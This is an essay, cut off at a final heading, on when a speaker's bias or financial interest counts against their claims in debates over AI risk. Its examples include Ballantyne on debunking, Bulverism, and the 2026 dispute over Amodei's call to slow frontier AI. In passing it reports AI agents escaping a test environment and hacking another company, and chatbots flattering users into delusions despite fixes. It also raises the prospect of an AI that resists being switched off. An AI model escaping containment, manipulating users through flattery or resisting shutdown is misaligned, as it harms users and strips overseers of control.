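Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, examines when people may reasonably discount what someone tells them by calling that person biased, which he calls debunking. His conclusion is weaker than that of the argument above. He argues only that if a thinker is biased about a question, we have reason to put less trust in what that thinker reports about it. He thinks the hard part is showing that the thinker is biased, and he considers four ways of doing so.

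Ballantyne rejects the argument that, since we are right, only bias can explain why a clever and well-informed opponent disagrees with us. He objects that anyone with an opinion could use this argument against anyone else, including people who know far more about the subject.

Suspecting bias is more reasonable when someone resists overwhelming evidence. Some members of the Flat Earth Society have seen the photographs from space and still believe that the earth is flat. Ballantyne accepts this reasoning but doubts that it applies to many of the disputes people care about, because in most of them neither side has evidence that strong. It doesn't apply to the question of whether a future AI would cause a catastrophe, since nobody can observe such a system yet.

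People may also appeal to their own neutrality. If I know that I am not biased, and one of us must be, then you are. The philosopher Richard Fumerton came close to this argument when he wrote that he has more self-knowledge than many academics he knows. Ballantyne compares people in this position to the pilot of a small aircraft above 10,000 feet. Thin air impairs her judgement, but her reasoning still seems good to her, so she needs an oxygen detector to tell whether she can trust her fuel calculations. Introspection is no more reliable for detecting bias, and psychologists have found that people see bias in others much more readily than in themselves.

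Ballantyne's last method is to point to a factor known to distort the kind of judgement in question. For example, at a school music contest, you think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man next to you thinks the opposite, but then you learn he is Aksel's father. You can now discount his opinion for a reason that doesn't depend on your own view of the performances. But if he is also a professional contest judge, trained to avoid favouring his own students, the family tie is no longer enough reason to discount his opinion.

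A critic who uses this method therefore has to show that the factor distorts such judgements and that it applies to the opponent. The critic must also look properly for anything that might counteract it, which people rarely do when they already expect their opponents to be biased. And the factor must not apply to the critic. If it does, Ballantyne warns, the strategy will "explode in our hands" and discredit both sides.

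The AI dispute meets these conditions much less well than the music contest does. We have all seen parents overrate their children, and other people can listen to the same performances and disagree with the parents. We have no such record of how well anxious people or proud engineers judge the risk of human extinction, because nobody can yet compare their judgements with the outcome.

Ballantyne's view is consistent with Lewis's. You can discount the father's opinion without first showing that he is wrong, and your reason is better if it doesn't assume that he is. Lewis was writing about people who want to reject an opponent's position, and discounting the father's opinion doesn't achieve that. It removes one vote for Aksel, but whether Kirsten played better still depends on how she played.

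### Trauma, worldviews and myths

The post "Consider chilling out in 2028" gives one of the most elaborate psychological explanations of people's fears about AI. It appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many of those people write. The post suggests that many very intelligent people carry a trauma from before they could speak, which affects how they see the whole world, and that when they describe the end of the world, an infant inside them is crying in the only way it can.

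One commenter called this Bulverism and explained it step by step. He also pointed to people outside LessWrong who expect a catastrophe for the same reasons, and asked how their argument could become wrong because a traumatized group had started making it too. That question is a good test of the claim that trauma explains the belief.

The author replied that readers had slightly misunderstood him. He put the chance that AI risk is nothing but psychological projection close to zero, though higher than he thought the community did. His main point was that strong psychological influences make it harder to tell what is real, and that nobody can know how far these influences have raised the estimates without checking. This claim is much more defensible, and if he is right about people on LessWrong, it is a reason to give less weight to their confidence. But he also said that he had not gone through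 and refuted the arguments for AI risk, so he had given no reason to think that the arguments are wrong.

The title of Sigal Samuel's Vox article, *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, is much harsher than the article itself. Samuel compares *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, with the view that AI is a normal technology. She says that many of the book's arguments are "alarmingly compelling", and explains one of them at some length. The argument is that companies grow language models from huge amounts of text instead of designing them part by part, so nobody fully understands how the models work or can easily prevent bad results. For example, chatbots have flattered some users into delusions, although nobody trained them to, and they kept flattering people after the companies tried to stop it.

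But when Samuel turned to the other side, she found its arguments compelling too, and it felt strangely hard to consider both at once, as with the drawing that looks like a rabbit one moment and a duck the next. She took this as a clue that these were two worldviews, by which she means assumptions, ways of interpreting evidence, predictions and values that fit together into one story. A bad assumption is hard to see from outside such a story, so she proposes to break both worldviews into their parts.

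This is good advice, and unlike the title, it treats the two sides equally. Still, the word "worldview" can be misused. The difficulty Samuel describes lies with the reader, who could have the same trouble with two ordinary but complicated theories. If the worried are told that they have a worldview, they can agree and ask which part of it is mistaken. We don't need to settle whose worldview is right to study whether companies can correct a chatbot's flattery.

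An essay in Prospect puts more of the blame on the industry. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with everyone's lives. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, then put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent. Journalists hardly questioned either of them, apparently because they assumed that people who build the technology know best. According to the writer, the industry has spent years promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions the rest of us can't understand, so successfully that it now seems to believe the myth itself.

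The complaint about journalists is fair, because Hubinger's number is testimony and it is reasonable to ask how he arrived at it. But the writer can't be right that the real counter-argument is about "the framing" and not about numbers or probabilities. If the chance of extinction really is above 10 per cent, describing it differently won't make anyone safer. Another problem is that nothing people in the industry say could count against the writer's explanation, since it holds that an executive who cynically exaggerates the danger is exploiting the myth and one who is sincerely afraid has fallen for it.

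The writer does also discuss the technology. He or she considers artificial general intelligence, which usually means a system that can match people at most mental tasks, an arbitrary collection of abilities that companies happen to find measurable and profitable. The writer adds that AI's real successes come from systems that do one thing well, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. People worried about AI ought to answer these points. They could say that a system can be dangerous without having a complete human mind, and the writer partly agrees, conceding that AI could cause havoc in the wrong hands.

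### "Deniers" and a bitter pill

People who worry about AI risk explain the sceptics' views in much the same way. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) compares doubts about AI risk with the denial of climate change, and refers to "deniers" who often call themselves sceptics. He gives several reasons why people doubt the danger: some know nothing about AI, others are experts in a different part of it, and others have never read the literature or have met only weak versions of the arguments. He adds that many have careers and share options that depend on AI developing without restrictions.

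He is more careful than the word "deniers" suggests. He applies "denial" mainly to people who reject the risks of existing systems. He thinks "skepticism" is a reasonable label for doubts about the risks of future superintelligence, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a system that doesn't exist. He says AI risk sceptics are very smart and ethical people. He also admits a bias of his own, since he would benefit professionally if AI safety flourished.

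Yampolskiy also answers the sceptics' arguments, briefly but on the merits. Some sceptics say that we can always switch a dangerous AI off, and he replies that this often doesn't work even with computer viruses, which are far less capable. He also says that if superintelligence is a long way off, the work needed to make it safe may take even longer. A sceptic can dispute these answers, for instance by pointing out that a virus survives because it has copied itself to many machines, so the comparison holds only if a dangerous AI would manage to do so too. But these are arguments about AI, and their strength doesn't depend on whether the sceptics have a personal stake in the matter.

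The psychological part is weaker. Yampolskiy defines denial as doubt that contradicts "the scientific consensus on AI risk", and his evidence for a consensus comes largely from the AI safety community and from open letters. When sceptics say that most AI researchers are not worried, he calls this a misrepresentation and adds that it wouldn't matter if it were true, because two and two would not make five even if all mathematicians believed it. That is true, but it applies equally to the consensus he relies on. He also writes that a sharp mind could hardly study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced. Ballantyne allows this reasoning against the Flat Earth Society, but it needs evidence as strong as the evidence that the Earth is round, and Yampolskiy concedes he doesn't have that for superintelligence.

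He recognizes the fallacy when others use it against his own side. One objection he may analyse in future work is the claim that AI risk researchers are uneducated or crazy, "so they are wrong".

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) are ambivalent about discussing motives in their longer survey, *AI Risk Skepticism*. They sort the sceptics' arguments by "the type of mistaken thinking involved", under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion", and hope to reveal the sceptics' motivations. Later they write that they cannot "in good faith" comment on whether any sceptic has a hidden agenda, and suggest that readers ask about motives on both sides.

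The headings present the sceptics as wrong before the reader has seen their arguments. But many of the answers below the headings do address those arguments. For example, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a good reply to Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars. The reply is that we already devote huge resources to making AI more capable, so a better analogy would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they arrived.

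*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a subtler case. In the LessWrong thread *Is there not legitimate disagreement about this premise of IABI,ED?*, enfascination (2025) quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with strange purposes would not create a future full of flourishing people, because this would not be the most efficient way to fulfil those purposes. They compare this to the way people do not make sure that their houses contain a prime number of stones. They add that they could end the chapter there, but in their experience "this bitter pill is often hard for people to swallow".

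enfascination objected that this treats disagreement as emotional avoidance. In his or her view, the authors expect nobody to disagree for good reasons, and anyone willing to accuse others of motivated reasoning should admit the possibility in themselves. A commenter named Cole Wyeth replied that no rule of good argument forbids people to point out a possible bias. He thought the authors were being unusually honest in saying that they expected motivated disagreement, and noted that they went on to give further arguments for the readers who still disagreed.

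Wyeth is right that this isn't Bulverism in Lewis's sense, because Yudkowsky and Soares argue both before and after the remark. It is closer to poisoning the well, because a reader with doubts has just been told that people find the conclusion hard to bear, and may wonder whether the doubts come only from that. Yudkowsky and Soares could easily have added that some people hesitate for other reasons.

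A third commenter in the thread identified one such reason. Human flourishing is, almost by definition, not the most efficient way to achieve some alien purpose, but it is less clear whether people could still flourish under an AI that pursued its purposes a little less efficiently than it could. The commenter takes the book's answer to be that human flourishing is a narrow target, which we are very unlikely to hit without much better understanding and control of AI. That is a substantial claim, and someone could doubt it without being afraid of the conclusion. When Wyeth asked enfascination which strong argument the book had failed to address, enfascination left the question for another thread, so their argument about whether disagreement was legitimate mostly left out the reasons for disagreeing.

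### When both sides have an explanation

In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter to readers of The Batch, Ng asks why well-informed people worry about "unrealistic dangers", and so assumes from the start that they are wrong. He suggests that some companies want to impress investors or burden competitors with regulation, and that people who say alarming things win attention and praise, which encourages them to say more.

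But Ng then says that the motives behind any particular person's actions are hard to guess, so when he argues about a policy he usually sticks to its effects, such as whether it would stifle open-source software. He finds motives useful for empathizing with people and predicting what they will do. He also thinks people should state their own, and declares that he is strongly in favour of open source. The second half of the letter is a good reply to the first. In Ng's defence, he had warned in an earlier letter of the harm done by exaggerated fears, and here he describes incentives in general more than individuals. But this letter gives readers several reasons to distrust people worried about AI without giving any reason to think they are mistaken.

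The same kinds of explanation keep turning up on both sides.

| Supposed source of error | Said about the worried | Said about the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Prospect: the industry profits from a long tradition of stories about rebellious machines. | Yampolskiy: researchers are so tired of the Terminator that they link all talk of AI risk with Hollywood. |
| Self-image | The Batch: warning of disaster allows people to play the saviour. | Yampolskiy: people whose self-worth depends on their abilities do not want to hear that machines may surpass them. |
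| Habit | The Batch: people who have said something alarming feel obliged to remain consistent. | Yampolskiy: members of sceptics' organizations are predisposed to question everything. |
| Temperament | The LessWrong post: early trauma makes the whole world look threatening. | Yampolskiy: people tend to think that bad things are less likely to happen to them. |

Every explanation in the table is plausible. But we should expect to hear the middle column said about the worried, and the right-hand column about the sceptics, whether advanced AI is harmless or about to kill us all. Hearing these explanations is therefore almost no evidence of which side is right.

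The two sides need not be equally biased, and one may well be thinking much more clearly than the other. But to show this, a critic would have to measure the bias or meet Ballantyne's conditions, and telling a plausible story does neither. Joshua Mugg and Muhammad Ali Khalidi raise a further difficulty in *The bias paradox*: how can people who attribute bias to others be sure that they are not biased in doing so?

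Learning more about bias may not help. In "Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People", Yudkowsky warned that someone who knows about many biases can always find one to pin on an argument he dislikes. If he never looks for them in the arguments he likes, each new bias he learns about makes his judgement worse. The warning is especially relevant to Yudkowsky's own readers, many of whom know a lot about biases. Ballantyne reports that psychologists are pessimistic even about their trained colleagues' ability to correct for their own biases. One common technique is to argue against one's first opinion, but trying harder to do this often leaves people more convinced that they were right.

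Some people therefore want outsiders to judge such disputes. Ballantyne points to editors and college deans who step aside when they have a personal connection to a case. Yampolskiy, who accepts that AI safety researchers have biases too, suggests juries of scientists from other fields. This is in some tension with his complaint that people without training in AI safety comment on it too freely, though jurors would at least be assigned to study the evidence. They would also have to assess the arguments for a catastrophe, because they could not decide the case from each side's account of the other's psychology.

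Once someone has shown that an argument fails, it can be honest and useful to ask why people believed it. Russell used the example of a coffee-fetching robot to show that LeCun was wrong to treat self-preservation as an instinct. After that, it makes sense to ask why so able a scientist misread the argument. One likely reason is the term "self-preservation" itself, which people worried about AI risk can replace. If they had begun by saying that LeCun's job at Facebook prevented him from understanding the argument, they would have had no reason to examine their own wording.

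## When a speaker's interests count as evidence

LeCun's job at Facebook had no bearing on whether Russell's robot would press the button, because anyone can check the algebra. Most people can't check a claim about an unreleased model or a company's safeguards that way. They have to decide how far to trust the person making it, so it matters what that person stands to gain.

### Arguments that replace the speaker

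Yudkowsky sets out the principle in Read the Sequences' *Argument Screens Off Authority*. Suppose a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks and give no reasons. A sensible listener would believe the geologist. But if both then present full, equally good technical cases and their references check out, the geologist has at most a small advantage, provided the listener can follow the arguments.

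Yudkowsky draws this as a chain of causes. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and those arguments persuade experts. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that a good argument exists somewhere. A listener who already has the argument no longer needs the sign:

P(true | argument, expert's belief) = P(true | argument)

Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that an argument "screens off" the authority of the person making it. He compares this to a pavement that is slippery 90 per cent of the time when a sprinkler is running. If the sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night, someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9 per cent. Someone who can see the sprinkler running should say 90 per cent, whatever the hour. A speaker's credentials and interests matter only as clues to whether there is a good argument behind the belief, so both stop mattering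 once the argument itself can be judged.

Yudkowsky admits that the screening is never complete. A good authority is more likely to know of any evidence on the other side, and some steps in an argument rest on judgement that took thirty years to acquire. A speaker's interests can become relevant again for the same reasons. A speaker with something to sell may know of an objection and leave it out, so it helps to ask a competent opponent what is missing.

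### What a warning is worth

A listener who can't check the argument has only the warning to go on. How much it should change his estimate of the danger depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the warning is if the danger is serious than if it isn't. Suppose he starts by thinking there is a 20 per cent chance that a danger is serious, and that three experts would behave as follows (the numbers are invented).

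| Speaker | Chance of a warning if the danger is serious | Chance of a warning if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Listener's estimate after the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no stake | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 67% |
| Profits from alarm | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.06 | 21% |
| Loses money by warning | 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 | 88% |

A chance of 20 per cent means odds of 1 to 4. The disinterested expert's warning multiplies those odds by 8, which gives 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. The expert who profits from alarm was likely to warn whether or not the danger was serious, so his warning barely changes the estimate. As with the anxious researcher, his bias is no reason to go below 20 per cent. His silence would be stronger evidence. He is half as likely to stay silent when the danger is serious as when it isn't, so his silence should lower the estimate to about 11 per cent.

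The expert who loses money by warning usually keeps quiet even when the danger is serious, but when he does warn, his warning is the most persuasive of the three. So when someone objects that a speaker has an interest, we also need to know whether that interest favors warning or keeping quiet.

### True statements, carefully chosen

An interested speaker can mislead people without saying anything false. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines a coin that is biased two to one towards either heads or tails, with equal probability. He flips it ten times, reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads, and asks how likely it is that the coin favours heads.

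He answers that it could be almost anything, depending on how he chose which flips to report. If he picked those three before looking, the report counts as three heads in a row, and the chance is 8 in 9. If he reports every head and leaves out the tails, the listener can infer that the other seven flips were tails, and the chance falls to 1 in 17.

The same applies to an AI company that decides which of its test results to publish, or a critic who collects only the company's failed predictions. dkl9 (2023), in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero*, adds that one-sided arguments are still some evidence, because many false claims are hard to argue for convincingly. A weak argument can even be evidence against the claim it is meant to support. A comment on *What Evidence Filtered Evidence* points out that if a skilled and motivated advocate can offer only weak signs that a box contains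 a diamond, the box is probably empty. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away* makes the same point with a statistical model, in which a listener who assumes he has heard the other side's best argument may reasonably move further from that side when the argument is weak.

Yudkowsky warns against dismissing every unwelcome argument because the speaker selected the evidence. People who are annoyed by an opposing argument usually already know their own side's best arguments, so the selection hides little from them and they still have to deal with the facts. In a comment under *The Bottom Line*, his essay about a clever arguer hired to sell a box, he adds that "my opponent is only arguing cleverly" is itself a clever argument.

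### The quarrel of September 2026

In September 2026 this became a dispute about what kind of speaker the head of an AI company is. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced in a post that he had resigned from Anthropic, and wrote that people working in AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* reports that the post had more than 172 million views.

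Four days later Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He argued that AI was advancing too quickly, largely because it now helped build its successors. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the leading companies with the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits with their governments' help, and that those governments try to coordinate with China. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon endorsed the general idea.

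The replies quickly turned to motives. On 13 September David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", told the companies to slow down without waiting for permission and to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes his post at length. Huang and Isaac, in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*, quote Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who called the plan "a cartel by any other name". They also report that Jensen Huang of Nvidia had already accused AI companies of stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products. Vice President JD Vance spoke of a "Trojan horse", as Galbraith reports in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (2026), and President Trump called the warnings of catastrophe "a hoax".

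Trump's charge is about the danger itself, so it needs evidence about AI, while Sacks's is mainly about motives and policy. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (2026) quotes a May 2025 podcast in which Sacks called superintelligence beyond human control and widespread job losses "legitimate things to worry about". But he thought Anthropic was exaggerating them far beyond the evidence, and he suspected "an agenda". Someone could agree with all of that and still think the danger is serious enough to regulate.

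The Week also summarizes two editorials that disagreed about how seriously to take Amodei's and Altman's warnings. The Financial Times thought the world should listen when executives who had been competing "hell-for-leather" said it was time to back off, treating them as people who lose money by warning. National Review was suspicious of "early movers who call for government regulation", since they would profit from alarm if the government entrenched them. To choose between these readings, one needs to know what the executives would have said if they had thought there was little danger.

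### Two explanations of the same essay

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control over its regulators and uses the rules for its own benefit. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that this is how regulation usually works. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* uses his theory to answer Trump, who had asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

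There are plausible precedents. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new trunk airline in forty years. Malone News, a newsletter hostile to AI regulation, points to the large Chicago meatpackers in *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*. They supported federal inspection from 1891 because it helped them regain access to European markets. When Congress extended inspection in 1906, they made sure the Treasury kept paying for it, while their smaller competitors had to meet the same requirements.

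Applied to AI, the theory starts with audits, a fixed cost that Anthropic can easily absorb and a start-up cannot. Companies that agree on how fast to develop AI risk breaking antitrust law, and Amodei wanted the government to make talks about such agreements possible. His September essay didn't mention product liability, which grows with the harm a product does and would therefore cost Anthropic more than a start-up. The evaluators he favoured also have ties to his company. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, METR, which he named, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

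The other explanation is that Amodei means what he says. He thinks that AI could escape human control, that others will build it whatever he does, and that a careful company at the front can get them to behave better. Someone who believed this would warn the public. He would also want rules for everyone, because a company that slows down alone lets its rivals overtake it. He would probably know, fund and hire other people who had worried about AI before there was much money in it, so we would expect the ties to METR under this explanation too.

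Asking for regulation and having friends among the evaluators therefore do little to tell the two apart. Other facts should do better.

| What to check | If the aim is protection from competitors | If the aim is to reduce the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | The company asks for rules and gives up little before they arrive. | It delays or withholds products while rivals carry on. |
| Content of the rules | They weigh most on smaller firms, shield the leaders from lawsuits and override stricter state laws. | They bind the leaders first and leave lawsuits and state laws in place. |
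| Pledges | The company drops them when they become expensive. | It revises them as it learns, sometimes to its own disadvantage. |
| Earlier views | The worry appears when there is a market to protect. | The worry is older than the money. |

### The record so far

The sceptics were right at first about how little AI companies were giving up. On 16 September Eric Hal Schwartz noted in TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* that nobody had named a model that the new caution would delay. On 30 November Amodei published a second essay. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It had also barred each new frontier model from helping to build the next one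 for 14 days. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) adds that Anthropic had put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it got better at detecting misuse. Google, meanwhile, had released four frontier models since mid-October.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that this did Anthropic very little harm. Nobody outside the company saw the original training date or will be able to confirm the new one. Anthropic had released models on 22 September and 9 November and listed its shares on 19 November, so the products that mattered for the flotation came out as planned. The shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement, though an index provider was adding the stock that day, which forces some funds to buy it.

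The sceptical blogger accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus. False statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, so Anthropic had a strong reason not to lie, and this is a good use of interests as evidence. The delay looks like a real but modest sacrifice. Amodei claimed a larger one in October, when he said that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and so probably lost a good part of a lead of several months.

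Sacks deserves credit for naming a test in advance. "So just do it", he told the companies, adding that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". By that standard, Anthropic's November delay is evidence that the company was sincere. Sacks also wanted the companies to stop making their preferred rules a condition of slowing down. Amodei kept asking for the rules, but the delay didn't depend on getting them.

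The rules also look less like regulatory capture than they did in September. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes a proposed law that would apply only to frontier companies. A company that wanted to crush start-ups would be unlikely to exempt them. The law would also leave companies open to lawsuits, let states impose stricter rules, and let regulators block a leading company's training runs as well as its releases.

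It might still want to stop them from growing. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that only companies with many lawyers could meet the frontier rules, so the existing frontier companies would help write the rules and then keep others out. The proposed waiting period is harder to interpret. Amodei wants a frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to build the next. If everyone waits equally long, the leader stays ahead. But if AI-assisted research is widening the leader's advantage, as Sacks said the companies were claiming, the leader loses most from the wait.

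The evidence on pledges is worse for Anthropic. In February 2026 it dropped an earlier promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as a critic would expect once the promise had become expensive. The best defence is in Karnofsky (2024). *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* describes such commitments as first versions, which companies should try out and revise as they would a product. Karnofsky published this more than a year before Anthropic's change, so he wasn't making excuses for that decision, but his family connection to the company is a reason not to take his word for it. He suggests that critics look at how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they have listed as open. Critics could also check whether the revisions sometimes make the commitments stricter at the company's expense.

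Amodei was worried about AI risk before he made his fortune. In 2016, while he worked at Google, he was the first-named author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper on how machine-learning systems might cause accidents. His 2023 request to the Senate for a testing and auditing regime is weaker evidence, because by then he had a company and investors. Money may also have affected his views since, even though the worry came first.

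Critics who are themselves worried about AI are no easier on him. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and at other times has no choice. That seems fair. Neither hypothesis explains everything, and a man can fear a technology and also want his company to win. An outsider should give his warnings some weight, but less than those of someone with nothing to gain.

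Much of the quarrel didn't depend on Amodei. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, a column first published in the Financial Times, lists several possible ulterior motives, including a wish to escape a ruinously expensive race or to form a cosy cartel. The columnist calls these suspicions natural, then supports a slowdown because the risks are unknown, possibly huge and hard to contain. Readers can dispute that reason without judging Amodei's character.

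Guesses about hidden aims can also point in opposite directions. Sacks said that Amodei's plans for regulation would let China win. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, in China, called the September essay an attempt to hold China back. Amodei does want to slow American companies down while tightening controls on chip exports. These aims are in tension, and each critic can point to one of them. It is more useful to ask how the plan would affect the two countries' positions than which country he secretly favours.

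### Who pays for the opposition

Sacks's allies extended their suspicion from Amodei to Coxon. The Townhall columnist notes that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for at most four months, and that the Wall Street Journal published its story 18 minutes before he posted. The first three accounts to spread his post belonged to people whose groups receive money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which directs donations from Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor. In a researcher's sample of 3,500 accounts that reposted it, 76 per cent were foreign.

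Coxon's short tenure matters because it limits what he can have seen from the inside. The timing shows that he planned the publicity, as people who resign in protest often do. The proportion of foreign accounts means little unless we know the proportion for other posts that spread around the world. None of this shows that he was insincere, still less that he was wrong.

Johnston (2026) applied the same method to the other side in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, written for Model Republic. He has a stake of his own, because he founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for stricter safety practices at AI companies, and was investigating attacks on his own movement. With the help of AI tools, he collected more than 10,000 tweets, identified dozens of accounts that attacked AI safety advocates, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. Posts using each line spiked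 after Coxon resigned.

Many of the busiest accounts had links to the White House, the AI industry or political groups working on the industry's behalf. They included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Leading the Future, a political group tied to the industry. Johnston concludes that the accusation of a paid influence campaign "fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". He concedes that many well-funded groups also promote concern about AI risk and some of the critics he found had no known ties to the industry.

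The links are useful to anyone who thought these accounts were independent. But his method can't distinguish a coordinated campaign from people reacting to the same news. He searched for accounts that promoted the backlash, so finding that they did isn't surprising, and we would expect a spike after a famous resignation in either case. He also says that versions of these arguments had been around for a long time, which suggests that some of the people making them already believed them.

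A stronger case for coordination would need evidence of payments, shared instructions, or matching phrases that appeared before the writers could have copied one another. It would also need a comparison with the accounts that promoted Coxon. Even proof of payment wouldn't settle every argument. For example, one of the nine lines of attack was that existing liability law can substitute for new regulation. Lawyers can assess that claim without knowing who funded the tweet, by examining whether a company would have to pay for a disaster its model caused and whether it could afford to.

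### Incentives across a whole field

Incentives that affect a whole field are harder to judge. In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a post called "The AI Timelines Scam" that social pressures were making people expect powerful AI too soon.

Taylor thought some of the pressure came from money. The founder of the Human Brain Project predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years. The project won about 1.3 billion euros from the European Union, and many people already considered it a failure by 2013. Fear of rivals also helps attract funding, as when Americans used Japan's Fifth Generation computer project of the 1980s to argue for more money. Taylor added that the field had treated critics badly. After the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked its methods in 1965, colleagues in AI avoided having lunch with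 him.

Taylor's most important example was an organization which claimed that human-level AI would probably arrive within 20 years, but kept many of its reasons secret because they might help someone build it sooner. That left listeners with only its testimony. To the objection that she should discuss the technical arguments instead of the people, she replied that nobody can judge those arguments in isolation, because social pressures also affect which papers are accurate and which ones people get to read. Readers therefore face the same problem of selected evidence, even though no single person selects it.

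One commenter objected to Taylor's word "scam" because she said she mostly meant unconscious bias, and readers would take it as an accusation of lying. He also said most people he knew who expected AI soon worked for nonprofits, so business pressures had little to do with them. Another commenter replied that nonprofits and universities also gain when a technology looks dangerous, because people then want their advice.

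The commenter who disliked the word "scam" also thought someone could write an equally persuasive essay about bias in the other direction. Another reader outlined one, arguing that many AI researchers remembered how funding had collapsed after earlier waves of hype, so they preferred cautious forecasts that sounded respectable. Others defended the secrecy, pointing out that physicists who suspected nuclear weapons were possible had good reason not to discuss it openly. Someone suggested that people with secret reasons should still publish their forecasts and say how much of each depended on what they couldn't share.

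Six years later, a reader returned to the thread and admitted to having been "way too bearish" about the practical effects of AI. Whatever their incentives, the people who talked AI up in 2019 had been right that most others underrated it. This doesn't refute Taylor. She had allowed that AI might change the world within 20 years, and the pressures she described may have been real. But people couldn't conclude that the field's forecasts were too high just because it had reasons to exaggerate, since other pressures pushed the forecasts down and no one had measured the strength of either.

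### AI debates as contests over power

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders go further in a 2023 essay, posted on Schneier on Security as *AI Risks*. They think people who argue about AI are also fighting over control, resources and accountability, and that legislators who miss this will be misled. They describe three factions. "Doomsayers" fear extinction, "reformers" care about present injustices such as biased policing, and "warriors" talk about national security and competition with China. A listener can partly identify the factions by their vocabulary, since doomsayers talk about safety, reformers about ethics and warriors about security.

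Their approach suits policy debates, because policies create winners and losers. A licensing system may keep out small firms whatever its supporters intend, so legislators should ask who will write the rules and who will pay. Schneier and Sanders call for a publicly run AI project and stronger limits on corporate power, and both could be good ideas whether or not AI might one day kill everyone.

It works much less well on that last question. Their main argument against the fear of extinction is a remark by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that the danger will not be sudden, so people will see it coming and have time to change course. That claim is relevant, and they could have defended it at length, but they spend more space on the views and associations of people who worry about extinction, including Musk's reported wish to limit the vote to parents. The first reader to comment on Schneier's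 site asked what Musk's views on other subjects had to do with AI risk, and called this an attempt to discredit a concern by association. He added that he worried because he thought such AI might arrive within ten years, not because he put the distant future ahead of living people.

Speakers' positions also change. In 2023 Schneier and Sanders grouped Mark Zuckerberg with Altman as leaders asking for regulation that would protect the dominant companies. Huamani reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) that by September 2026 Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown and said that each company should make its own technology safe. Meta's interests at the time can explain both positions, but nobody could have used an explanation that fits either one to predict which he would take.

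### How to raise a conflict of interest

People who bring up an opponent's interests should say which claim those interests affect, what we would expect to see if the suspicion were right, and what would count against it. Otherwise the remark is hard to distinguish from Bulverism, which means assuming that someone is wrong and explaining why they believe it instead of showing the error.

People often point out that Jensen Huang sells chips. This is irrelevant to any argument of his that others can check. But Huamani also quotes his assurance that market forces are enough and "we don't need any new laws", and his interest matters there if people are inclined to believe him because he knows the industry. If his sales explain that view, he should object most to rules that would reduce demand for chips, and less to rules that wouldn't affect it, such as a duty to report accidents. If he opposed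 both kinds equally, a general dislike of regulation would explain his view better. If he supported a limit on training runs that would cost Nvidia billions, his critics should drop the suspicion and give his word more weight than that of someone with no chips to sell.

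## What accusations of bias do to a disagreement

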